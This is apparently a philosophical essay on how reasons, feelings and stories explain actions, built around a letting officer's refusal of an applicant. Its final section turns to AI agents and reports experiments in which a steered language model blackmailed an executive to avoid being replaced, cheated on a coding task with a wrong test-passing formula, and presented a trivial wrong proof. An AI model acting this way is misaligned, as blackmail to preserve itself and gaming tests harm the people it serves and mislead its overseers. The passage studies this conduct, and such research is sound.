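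Scarantino and Nielsen propose that an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain goal, and that this tendency takes priority over whatever else the person is doing. The goal of fear is to avoid a danger, and the goal of anger is to remove an obstacle that the person blames for something. On this view, several of Hursthouse's acts do serve the emotion's goal. Ruffling a lover's hair, for example, brings the lovers closer. Other acts happen when something blocks the goal. John cannot be close to his wife, so he gets close to her clothes. Someone upset by a call from the boss cannot get at the boss, and kicks the door instead. Scarantino and Nielsen compare the kick to the behaviour of a male stickleback that cannot mate because the female does not respond enough, and instead moves as if ventilating a nest. They admit that biologists disagree about what causes such behaviour in animals, so the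 comparison does not yet explain the kicked door.

Smith's explanation is probably true but not very informative, Goldie's covers only acts with a symbolic target, and Döring's does not explain the force of the feeling. The accounts from Yip and from Scarantino and Nielsen are stronger, and they are more alike than they first appear. Scarantino and Nielsen allow for a process of "rational control" that checks an emotion's goal against the person's other values and works out how to pursue it. This process looks very much like reasoning from beliefs and desires, as Yip notes about an earlier version of the theory. The case of the two Johns shows that a belief and a desire do not explain everything about an emotional act, but they may still be among its causes.

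Both accounts also imply that an explanation of the officer's refusal is incomplete if it leaves out her unease. She always wants to avoid arrears, but on most days she lets flats to people on modest incomes. If her unease explains this refusal, she would normally have decided differently about the same form had she been calm.

### Acting from a feeling and for a reason

An agent might act out of emotion and also see a reason to act that way. In *The Problem of Expressive Action*, Bennett (2021) defends this possibility against three challenges. The Wrong Explanation Challenge is that someone who kicks a broken-down car does it out of anger, and that explaining the kick by a purpose is a mistake. The Redundancy Challenge is that the anger fully explains the kick, so a reason would add nothing to the explanation. The No Further Justification Challenge is that if we ask why an angry person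 kicks a car, we can only say that angry people do that kind of thing.

Bennett's main example comes from the *Iliad*. After Hector kills Patroclus, whom Achilles loved, Achilles kills Hector and drags his body round the walls of Troy while Hector's father watches. Kovach and De Lancey would explain this as the output of the kind of automatic emotional programme that humans share with other animals. Bennett thinks that grief does not explain enough, since Patroclus's mother would presumably have grieved without doing anything similar. Achilles is proud and not used to losing, so he takes the death as his own defeat. By degrading Hector's body, he refuses to accept that such a man could have defeated him. This explanation lets us say what Achilles saw in the act, however appalling we find it.

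Bennett calls the kind of reason involved an *expressive reason*, meaning a reason to do something that does justice to a situation without necessarily trying to change it. A believer kneels in church because lowering oneself is a fitting response to something higher. Someone who embraces a grieving friend knows the embrace will not bring anyone back. Bennett uses examples like this to argue against Goldie's appeal to wishes. If the embrace acted out an impossible wish, people would think it irrational once they realised this, but most people who reflect on such an embrace still think it was right.

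Bennett's argument defeats the Redundancy Challenge and the No Further Justification Challenge in the case of Achilles, because Achilles' grief doesn't explain his particular act and there is plainly more to say about it. The Wrong Explanation Challenge still works against anyone who insists on finding a purpose, but not against reasons that are not purposes. Kicking a car is harder for Bennett to explain. He leaves open at one point how far his account extends to simple acts such as jumping for joy, and it is difficult to see what kicking a car does justice to. All three challenges still seem to hold for acts like that.

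An interpreter can also find an expressive reason that the agent did not act on. Bennett accepts that people may kneel or embrace only because they have learned that this is what one does, and understand the point later. His reading of Achilles is convincing partly because Homer describes Achilles's state of mind at length. Nobody has described the officer's state of mind in this way. An interpreter could probably present her refusal as a fitting response to something in her situation, but that explanation might have no connection to how she decided.

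### Moral dumbfounding

If feelings often come first, people may look for reasons only afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that this is how moral judgement usually works. Some of his best-known evidence concerns *moral dumbfounding*, in which people stand by a moral judgement even though they cannot support it with reasons.

In a study from 2000, Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy told participants about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When participants objected, an interviewer argued with them and reminded them that the story ruled out harm. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of participants said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and only 32% said so by the end. The remaining 68% were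 Haidt's evidence for dumbfounding. He concluded that a flash of revulsion had produced their judgement, much as Hume's claim about morality would suggest.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the participants did have reasons, but that the interview had discouraged them from giving those reasons. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it easy to believe that the siblings would keep their secret (average rating 83). They did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

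The researchers then interviewed 28 students in much the same way as Haidt's team. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. The average number of reasons they chose from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28 after the counterarguments. At some point 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded, yet all 21 said they still could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers questioned 17 of them about this inconsistency, all agreed they should not have given up their reasons. Most said they felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume the act was harmless.

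In a final study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over about six weeks. They took into account whether each student believed the act was harmless and whether the student thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Students who doubted that the act was harmless had a reason to condemn it, and so did students who thought that harmless acts can be wrong. After accounting for these beliefs, the researchers estimated that the rate of dumbfounding was about zero.

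This result doesn't show whether the students condemned the siblings because of these beliefs. As with the officer's two reasons, someone can have a good reason for a judgement but have reached it in some other way.

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people condemn Julie and Mark for the risk they took, just as we blame a drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone. In the study's version of the story, Julie and Mark are first cousins. The researchers asked 238 people how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences, and how wrong it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

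Stanley and colleagues tested whether thoughts of harm affect the judgement by having 329 people read about the cousins. Some also read about three ways things could have gone badly, such as a pregnancy, while the others read about three neutral differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read about possible harms rated the act's wrongness at 5.04 on average, compared with 4.57 for the others. The effect is small, but it shows that people who seem unable to justify their judgement may be responding to a reason.

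The same paper contains evidence that fits Haidt's view. In another experiment, 205 people rated their own disgust as well as the risk. For the cousins, judgements of wrongness correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). Disgust was also the better predictor in five of the six stories for which the researchers measured both. However, they did not try to make anyone more or less disgusted, and they point out that earlier research on dumbfounding had not done so either. These correlations therefore cannot show that disgust causes people to condemn the act.

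All these studies concern judgements about characters in a story, so they are only indirect evidence about why people act. The participants had nothing to decide or do, and a person who judges from disgust may still act on careful reasoning. But the results suggest some caution about questioning people. A colleague might question the officer for ten minutes, insisting that a postcode proves nothing, until she says, "I can't explain it, it just felt wrong." She may have had only a feeling, or she may have been worried about arrears and stopped saying so because the colleague had already dismissed it.

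### Does a feeling excuse an act or reveal character?

People often mention a feeling to soften blame. Scarantino and Nielsen describe a man who is terrified that snow is about to bring down his roof. He mistakes an ordinary crack for a sign of collapse, shouts confused instructions and gets his children outside without their coats. We blame him less for forgetting the coats than we would if he had been calm, because fear limited what he could think about. A feeling mitigates blame only to the extent that it interferes with the agent's judgement or self-control.

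The feeling itself may also be open to criticism. Bennett points out that we hold people accountable for having inappropriate or disproportionate emotions, as well as for failing to control them. He imagines saying to someone like Achilles, "I know you are grieving, but how could you do that?" Achilles's grief does little to excuse him, because the way he expresses it reveals his arrogance. By the end he seems almost to have forgotten that it was Patroclus who died.

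Hume compares Nero with Oedipus, who was innocent because he did not know that the man he killed was his father. Nero knew whom he was killing, but revenge, fear or self-interest was stronger in him than duty and humanity. Explaining his act by such a feeling makes it look worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thinks people are to blame for a bad act only if it came from a lasting passion or character trait. This seems too lenient towards someone who does one dreadful thing in an uncharacteristic rage. But it explains why we want to know whether a feeling was a passing panic or a settled contempt, even if the two would have been equally strong at the time.

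Two letting officers refuse the same applicant. One refuses because the applicant's address makes her uneasy. The other feels nothing about the address and applies the agency's policy that rent must not exceed 40% of a tenant's income. The uneasy officer has a weak excuse, because she was not in a panic and could have left the form until the next morning. Her unease is also evidence about her character, since it suggests that an address alone can make her wary of someone. The applicant could reasonably ask for a different officer to decide.

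The officer who applied the policy has revealed little about herself except that she follows rules. Another officer would have given the same answer, so the applicant's complaint is with whoever set the limit at 40%. This does not make a refusal on policy morally better than a refusal from unease. If the policy rejected everyone from that postcode, the agency would have deliberately adopted the discrimination that the uneasy officer committed on impulse, and it would affect far more people.

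In practice it may be hard to tell the two officers apart. Hume says that calm passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". An officer might sincerely believe that she is only applying the 40% limit, yet enforce it strictly for one street and overlook a few pounds for applicants from elsewhere. Her feeling would then be hidden from her, and her record would again be the best evidence of it.

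Even if an officer knows that she acted because an address made her uneasy, saying so may not explain much. She may look down on the people who live on that street, or her unease may come from a tenant from there who left owing rent last winter. Her explanation would be true in either case.

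## What does a story explain that reasons and feelings do not?

If the officer refused the applicant because the address made her uneasy, the applicant may still want to know where the unease came from. To find out, we have to look at what happened before the refusal, as a narrative explanation does.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that an act is intelligible only as an episode in some history, and that the idea of a single, isolated act is a useful but misleading abstraction. If he is right, reasons and feelings explain what people do only because we already have a story to fit them into.

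### The gardener and the stranger at the bus stop

MacIntyre points out that a man with a spade may be digging, gardening, taking exercise, preparing for winter and pleasing his wife all at once. To understand his digging, we have to place it in the yearly round of a household if he mainly wants the garden ready for winter, or in the history of a marriage if he mainly wants to please his wife. To find out which aim matters most, MacIntyre asks whether the man would keep digging if he discovered that it no longer pleased her. Davidson's account of reasons leads to this kind of counterfactual too, so MacIntyre is not offering stories as a substitute for causes. He thinks that anyone who puts an agent's aims in causal and chronological order is already writing a history.

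In his other example, a young man waiting for a bus tells the person beside him that the common wild duck is called *Histrionicus histrionicus histrionicus*. The sentence is clear, but we cannot tell what he is doing by saying it. MacIntyre suggests three histories that would make sense of it. The man may have mistaken his neighbour for someone who asked him about ducks in the library yesterday. His therapist may have told him to get over his shyness by saying anything at all to strangers. Or he may be a Soviet spy using a badly chosen password.

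MacIntyre argues that knowing the man's purpose may not be enough, because a purpose can be as baffling as the act. If the man says he was answering a question but agrees that nobody had asked him one, we still don't understand his remark. But the explanation seems to lack a belief rather than a history. Once we know that he wanted to be helpful and believed his neighbour had asked about ducks, the remark makes sense, and we have cited only what Davidson calls a primary reason. The encounter in the library explains why he believed this. MacIntyre's claim that *only* a history makes an act intelligible therefore looks too strong, although histories do explain things that reasons leave out.

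The example also shows how little it takes to make an act intelligible. MacIntyre tells each history in a sentence or so, and each makes the act completely understandable, though at least two of them would presumably be false.

### Causes, or a satisfying ending?

Philosophers disagree about what a story has that a list of events lacks. Noël Carroll thinks it is causal connection. Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, quotes Carroll's example: "Aristarchus hypothesized the heliocentric system and then centuries later Copernicus discovered it again." The two discoveries are on the same subject and in chronological order, but Carroll says this is not a narrative, because Aristarchus did not influence Copernicus. In a narrative, he holds, the earlier events must be causes that were necessary in the circumstances for the later ones, though they need not be sufficient. He thinks stories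 can explain things because they contain these causal connections.

Velleman answers with a story from Aristotle. A man murdered Mitys of Argos, and a statue of Mitys later fell on the murderer and killed him while he was watching a public spectacle. This is a good story even if the statue fell purely by accident. Velleman accepts that every plot contains causes, but he thinks events form a plot because they complete an "emotional cadence". Here, the murder makes us indignant and the murderer's death satisfies our indignation. Some emotions, such as fear, tend to start such a sequence because they arise suddenly and push people to act. Others, such as grief, tend to end one because they concern what has already happened and do not push people to change it. The final emotion also takes in the earlier ones, as triumph takes in the anxieties that came before it, so the audience is left with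 a settled attitude to the whole course of events.

People can confuse this settled attitude with knowing how the events came about. Velleman writes that an audience that has sorted out its feelings about the past "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". This often leads people to believe a story for no good reason. When two accounts of an event conflict, people sensibly tend to believe the one that explains it better, but they may apply the same habit to a story that only *feels* as if it explains better. Velleman suspects that most of us find the death of Mitys's killer more credible than such a bizarre coincidence deserves, and he warns philosophers of law against celebrating stories told in court.

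Carroll seems right about what explanation the applicant needs, and Velleman about what might persuade her that she has it. Suppose a colleague tells her that a tenant from the same street left owing rent, and that the officer has been careful ever since. Injury, blame and caution form a familiar sequence, so the applicant may think "of course" and stop asking whether the earlier tenant had anything to do with her case.

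### Two defences of stories

Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Narrative Understanding*, thinks stories are valuable because of what they enable readers to do and feel. He agrees with the critics that stories convey causes unreliably, because storytellers seldom state their hypotheses, compare them with alternatives or give their evidence. He also rejects the common defence that stories convey some other kind of information, such as the "meaning" of an event, since a writer who knows what an event means can simply say so.

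One of Prescott-Couch's examples is *Evicted* (2016), in which the sociologist Matthew Desmond follows landlords and tenants in Milwaukee. Desmond's causal claims would fit into a short paragraph. Evicted families lose most of their possessions, their children's schooling suffers, and they have to take whatever housing they can get, often expensive and in a dangerous area. But a reader who has imagined these events in detail can more easily work out how a change in the rules would affect a particular child. Prescott-Couch compares this with a telephone directory arranged by number, which contains the same information as an ordinary directory but lets us find out who rang. Stories can also lead readers to respond to other people's situations with appropriate concern. He counts this as part of understanding them, and adds that even if Velleman were right and readers had acquired only virtue,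 this would not be a very serious criticism.

That is a fair defense of Desmond, who also gathered eviction statistics from different cities. That defense is less reassuring when a story concerns one decision that nobody can inspect, because how we should respond then depends on which story is true. An officer whose manager blamed her unfairly deserves some sympathy, but if she would have turned the applicant away in any year, that sympathy is misplaced, however strongly the story evokes it.

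Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, argues that some events can be explained only by a narrative. He starts from what the philosopher Arthur Danto called *narrative sentences*, which describe an earlier event by referring to a later one. For example, "The fortieth President of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*" is true of 1951, when Ronald Reagan made the film, but nobody could have known it then. Roth thinks that when nobody could have predicted an outcome from what was known beforehand, we can explain it only by setting out the sequence of events that led to it.

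"The officer's distrust of that street began last winter" is a narrative sentence. It may be true, but nobody could have known it last winter, when there was only a tenant with unpaid rent. Roth goes further, holding that historical events exist only under a description, so the historian partly creates the event to be explained. This is more plausible for his main example, the Holocaust, than for a refusal that the applicant received in the post, because historians had to piece the Holocaust together as a single event from a vast number of separate acts and documents. But even in the letting case, whoever tells the story has to choose where it begins. The officer looks like a victim if it begins with the unpaid rent, while the agency looks responsible if it begins with a manager who punishes staff for every bad debt.

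### Filling in an unstable connection

Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, agrees with those who think stories explain by tracing causes, and tries to say which causal explanations have to be stories. She uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause, which is roughly that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening to change X alone would change Y or its probability. Such a relationship is *stable* if it holds in many circumstances and *unstable* if it holds in only a few.

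On Farrell's account, a narrative explanation explains one particular event whose connection with the first relevant cause is unstable. Her main example is the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's account of why humans, and not chimpanzees or bonobos, evolved such complex abilities to cooperate and to understand one another's thoughts. All three species descend from the same ancestor, so the ancestor's abilities alone do little to explain ours. Hrdy therefore adds events in between. A change in the environment favoured shared care of the young, shared care allowed longer childhoods, and longer childhoods allowed larger brains, on which natural selection could then act. Each event should make the outcome more probable, given the events already in the story.

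This helps to show when a story adds something. The officer in the previous section who applied a limit of 40% of income would have refused the applicant whatever had happened to her last winter, and so would any colleague who followed the policy. The connection between the limit and the refusal is stable, so stating the limit explains the refusal. But most officers who have had a tenant default do not then refuse people from the same street, so in the uneasy officer's case, "a tenant defaulted" explains little until we know what happened next.

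Farrell proposes three dimensions for judging a narrative explanation:

- how far the proposed events raise the probability of the outcome;
- how good the evidence is that those events happened;
- how good the evidence is that events of one kind cause events of the next.

The evidence for a story's events can be separate from the evidence for its causal links. Hrdy uses studies of living monkeys to argue that shared care of the young makes animals more tolerant of sharing food, but she needs other evidence that any of this happened among our ancestors. A story's coherence is not evidence of either kind. Farrell regards it as a condition for taking a hypothesis seriously, but not a reason to believe it.

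She also explains that a more detailed story is often better because added events can make the outcome more probable. As she says, this is true only if the events are well supported. If a story contains four independent events, each with an 80% chance of having happened, the chance that all four happened is only about 41%. Adding details can therefore make the ending seem more inevitable while making the story as a whole less likely to be true.

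### Two stories about the officer

Two different stories can end with the same refusal. In the *arrears story*, the officer let a flat to a man from the applicant's street, who left last winter owing four months' rent. Her manager held her responsible, and she has been uneasy about the street ever since. In the *contempt story*, the officer grew up near the street, her parents taught her that decent people did not live there, and she has looked down on its residents all her life.

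Both stories make the refusal more probable than it would be given only the applicant's income, but they differ over timing. If the officer has always despised the street, she should have been as likely to refuse its residents three years ago as she is today, whereas the arrears story implies that she changed last winter. How good each story is therefore depends on what we want to explain. Either might explain why she refused someone from that street, but only the arrears story explains why she would refuse this applicant after accepting a similar one two years earlier.

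The events in the arrears story are easier to check than those in the contempt story. The agency's accounts would show the debt, and there may be emails from the manager. It is much harder to establish what the officer's parents said at dinner thirty years ago. This is a reason for more confidence in the arrears story, but we should be careful about how much more, because people leave few records of how they came to despise their neighbours. We would expect little evidence even if the contempt story were true.

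To test the causal links, an investigator could check whether other officers refused more applicants who resembled a defaulter after their managers blamed them for the default. A similar study could test whether people who grow up hearing contempt for a neighbourhood treat its residents worse as adults. Finding either pattern would support a general connection but would not show that it affected this officer.

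The most useful evidence is whatever the two stories predict differently. Suppose the agency's files show that she let five flats to people from the street in the three years before the default, and none in the year since, although several applied. The contempt story does not by itself explain the five lettings. The arrears story fits, but so might a third, in which the agency adopted its 40% limit at about the time of the default. If it did, she should have refused more applicants on modest incomes from every street. If refusals rose only for this street, the arrears story is the best of the three. Roth recommends judging narratives in roughly this way, case by case and against their rivals.

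Even then, the files show a pattern, not what happened on the day. The officer may have become wary of the street and still have refused this applicant only because of the applicant's income. Other people can examine the traces left by the debt, the manager's email and the change in the officer's lettings. But nobody can observe the last step, from the officer's unease to this refusal, which is the step the applicant asked about.

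### People who do not see their lives as stories

Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), rejects two claims that he finds in MacIntyre and many others, that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they must do so to live well. He calls people *Diachronic* if they feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future, and *Episodic* if they do not. Henry James seems to have been Episodic when he described one of his early books as the work of quite another person, to whom he was at most a shy fourth cousin. Strawson describes himself as relatively Episodic. He knows a fair amount about his past and remembers some of his experiences, but he has no sense of his life as a narrative. If someone replies that even making coffee is a narrative, because the steps must be done in the right order, he considers the claim true but trivial.

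*Spectator to One's Own Life*, a reply from 2024, objects that Strawson's argument rests largely on his report of his own experience, and argues that a life without any sense of extending through time would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Lukić (2024) concludes more mildly that Strawson has shown a limit to the narrative view of the self without providing a real alternative. Caution is fair when a general theory of human life is based on one philosopher's experience. But Strawson needs only some people like himself to refute a claim about everybody, and his examples, who include Montaigne, do not obviously lack integrity.

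His objection weakens MacIntyre's picture of people living out their stories more than it weakens narrative explanation. An event can explain what someone does even if that person never thinks of it as part of a story. Strawson accepts this when he discusses psychotherapy, in which patients may learn that childhood events made them the way they are. He compares this to an adult learning that a scar came from falling out of a pram. Similarly, the default may have made the officer wary even if she considers last winter behind her or never thinks about it.

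The objection does matter when we ask the officer for her story. If she is Episodic, she may answer clumsily or have no story to tell, and a listener could easily mistake this for evasion. A fluent answer may be no more reliable. Strawson argues that the more people retell their past, the further they are likely to drift from the truth, even without vanity. John Dean, a former White House lawyer, testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Recordings later showed that he was largely right about each person's position but wrong about what they had said.

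### Why good stories are easy to tell about a hidden decision

Reasons and feelings can explain what moved an agent at the time of the act. A true story can also explain how she came to have them, why she acted now and not two years ago, and why she refused an application that a colleague would have accepted. Knowing this can change what people ought to do. If the arrears story is true, the agency could stop blaming officers for individual defaults, a change that would do little if the officer had refused out of lifelong contempt. The applicant may also find the officer easier to forgive, even though the applicant was still refused because of a stranger's debt.

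But the person who tells the story already knows how it ends. The officer has worked for years and has had hundreds of tenants, quarrels and bad mornings, and at least one of them will very likely seem to lead to a refusal. If others could observe how she decided, they could rule out most of these events at once. When they can't, the storyteller can choose the event that makes the most sense, and if Velleman is right, the listener's satisfaction will depend a good deal on how the sequence feels.

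A simple precaution is to ask whether the same events would have explained the opposite decision. Suppose the officer had accepted the applicant. A colleague could then have said that the same tenant's default had left the agency four months short of rent, that the manager was pressing her to fill empty flats, and that she took the next person who applied. That story is about as convincing as the arrears story. Unless there is evidence that the default made her more likely to refuse than to accept, it does not explain her refusal.

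The officer may not be able to settle the matter. She remembers the tenant and the argument with her manager, and she knows that she refused the applicant. If she did not notice what made her refuse, she may connect these events just as her colleague did and sincerely believe that she remembers the connection.

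## Do these kinds of explanation apply to machines?

People readily talk about the program at the second branch as they talk about the officer at the first. They may say that it thought the applicant was a risk, or that it didn't like her postcode. Comparing the program with a more capable machine helps show when such talk is literally true. The program produces only a number. Suppose a third branch uses a *language-model agent*, a language model connected to software that lets it act. The agent reads the applicant's form and emails, writes a plan in English and sends the reply. Its plan for this applicant includes the sentence "Rent is 52% of income, so she may fall behind; refuse."

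### Reasons why and reasons for which

Sandis (2021) points out in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* that there are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does. Its programming is one cause, and something in its surroundings triggers the behaviour. These are explanatory reasons, like the oversleeping that makes Sandis miss a lecture. He asks whether robots can also have motivating reasons, as he does when he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping.

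The scoring program refused the applicant because its developers had trained it on the records of past tenants and because it received her form. Neither fact shows that the program treated anything as a reason to refuse her.

### Dennett's test: does talk of beliefs predict well?

Machines can fairly easily meet the philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard for attributing beliefs and desires. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. Dennett held that the attribution is justified if it predicts the system's behaviour well. One of his early examples was a chess computer, whose opponent does better to assume that it wants to win than to study its circuits. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that if treating a system as an agent is useful, this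 is good evidence that it is one.

The scoring program does badly on this test, because ascribing beliefs and desires to it leads to a wrong prediction. If it wanted tenants who pay and believed that this applicant would not, it would take account of an offer by the applicant's mother to guarantee the rent. The program has no box for guarantors, so the offer would not change the score. A description of how the score depends on the form predicts this correctly.

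The agent at the third branch does better. If the applicant emails about her mother's offer, we would expect the agent to revise its plan, and a good one probably would. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents like this have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical theories. One is Jerry Fodor's theory that believing something involves having a sentence-like representation that plays the right part in a system. Designers build language agents to use their stored sentences much as people use beliefs, according to everyday psychology. The paper concedes that some theories might exclude these agents by tying belief to the internal organisation of human minds.

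*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should assume a coherent conversational partner has beliefs and desires unless there is evidence against it. An isolated mistake is weak evidence. For example, language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive words in chunks rather than letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The argument covers only mental states that don't require consciousness.

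A more serious difficulty is that a language model may have no stable beliefs to attribute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a stray sentence in an applicant's email can make a model acting as a letting agent lenient instead of cautious, it is hard to say what the model thought about arrears. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider separately whether models represent the world and whether they have dispositions to act. They find support for representations, but do not think the evidence as a whole is decisive.

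### Does the agent have reasons of its own?

Other critics would not be persuaded even by perfect predictions. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the intentional stance helps us predict a system's behaviour but does not show whether its states mean anything to the system. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a faulty thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks the same of language models, including those that write out their reasoning. A model may say that people should keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. It may also generate several answers and pick the most consistent one, but on Keshet's view it does not weigh them as competing reasons.

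*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the models' words lack literal meaning because the models lack the right kinds of intentions. If so, "Rent is 52% of income" would be a reason only for the people who read the plan. *AI and World Models* (2026) adds that people instinctively attribute minds to anything that can converse, and that this instinct misleads them about language models.

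The diagnosis explains why people might believe in machine minds even if there were none, but it doesn't show that there are none. Keshet's argument is stronger, but he concludes too quickly that reasons don't govern a model's behaviour because statistical correlations do. Whether a system responds to reasons depends on what it does when the reasons change. A statistical description of its workings doesn't settle that, just as a description of the officer's neurons doesn't show that she had no reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that current models already respond to reasons to some degree, since they have to track what their users want. It raises the question of why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own. One answer is that the system may have no reasons of its own, just as a detective can follow a thief's reasoning without wanting to steal.

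Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which plausibly requires an agent to regard its acts as its own. Explaining a refusal may require less. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the models as quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that a quasi-belief is what interpretivists, who share Dennett's general approach, call a belief. Chalmers only stipulates this definition, so he takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. The applicant could still learn from an explanation in these terms that a guarantor would probably change the result. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* avoids a yes-or-no answer by treating the ability to act for reasons as one of several dimensions of agency. The scoring program would rank near the bottom on that dimension,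 and the language-model agent somewhere above it.

The problem of the officer's two reasons also arises for the agent, however we describe its states. The agent has read the applicant's postcode as well as her income, and a dislike of the postcode would have predicted the same refusal. The intentional stance gives us no way to choose between reasons that predict the same act. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) therefore applies Davidson's requirement to language models, so that an objective explains what a model did only if it actually caused the behaviour. The paper also examines whether the objective belongs to the model. If experimenters instruct a model to pursue a goal and it deceives someone to achieve it, the instructions can fully explain the deception. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception avoids this problem.

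Having an aim of one's own seems to matter more for blame than for explanation. The officer may care about arrears only because her manager told her to, but the applicant's low income could still be her reason for refusing. A reasons explanation of the agent's refusal requires that the agent represented the income as counting against the applicant, given some aim, and refused because of this. The sentence in its plan is some evidence that it represented the income this way, but doesn't prove that it refused for that reason, because what a model writes about its reasoning may not match what produced its decision.

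### Turning desperation up and down

Researchers have found patterns inside language models that correspond to emotion concepts and affect what the models do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity characteristic of one emotion, such as desperation. They could then *steer* the model by adding this pattern to its activity, or subtracting it, while it worked.

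In one test, the model played an email assistant at a company. It learned from the company's emails that another system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers recorded how often it blackmailed him. They used an early version of the model here because the final one too often recognised the situation as a test. In another test, the model had to write code that added up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It could cheat with a formula that passed the tests but gave wrong answers for other lists. The researchers changed the model's internal activity by about 5% of its typical size.

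| Change to the model's activity | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the effects did not depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad. Adding a little "angry" made blackmail more common, but with a lot of "angry" the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, also found that effects on behaviour do not rise steadily with the strength of the emotion. Steering also affects small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) examined nine models from five families, and steering changed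 behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion adjustable values.

The rows of the table in which the researchers subtracted something are the most useful for explaining what the unaltered model did. Adding desperation shows only that it can produce blackmail, much as a drug might make a calm person violent. When the researchers subtracted desperation, blackmail fell from 22% to zero. This suggests that desperation was also contributing when nobody had interfered, and nobody could get evidence like this about the officer's unease.

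Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the patterns represent emotions and suggests they may represent situations, such as having few options left, that people usually describe in emotional language. A pattern extracted from stories about desperate characters will reflect their situation as well as their feelings. Peiris cites Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the model worked on a proof that could not succeed, its desperation pattern faded once it settled on a trivial trick, and patterns for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented a wrong answer. Peiris thinks this fits a change of situation better than an emotion, but an emotion also seems plausible, since people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

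Peiris makes a better point about a different finding. Both "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a character trait, made the model stop and think before a destructive action. This is easier to understand if both put the model in a situation that called for care. Peiris proposes checking whether the emotion patterns are active when a model conceals its actions. If their activity does not rise while other patterns linked to concealment are strongly active, emotions would not explain the concealment.

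### Whose emotion is it?

Saying that a person acted from fear implies that the person was afraid. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model may represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, much as a novelist can think about fear without feeling it. To show that an emotion is the system's own, researchers would need to find patterns that track the system's history, beyond what it has absorbed from human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same patterns are active whether the emotion belongs to the model's character, the user or someone in a story. The patterns also track whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text rather than lasting like a mood, although the model can draw on earlier ones.

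Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer to testing whether models act from states of their own. They had models write about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". Each model then reread its own text, and during the passages about one place, they added a pattern associated with good or bad feelings. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model where it would like to continue. The words were identical in every condition, so only hidden traces of the earlier processing could affect the answer. In five of seven models, a more positive pattern made the model favour the place more, and a negative one made it favour the place less.

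Berg and Kaiser then rewrote the passages so that a person named Maya visited the places. In the three models they tested, changing the passages about Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as changing the passages about its own visits. They conclude that the state mostly becomes a good or bad quality of the place, which anyone choosing can use. This is more like hearing that a restaurant is dreadful than remembering a miserable evening there.

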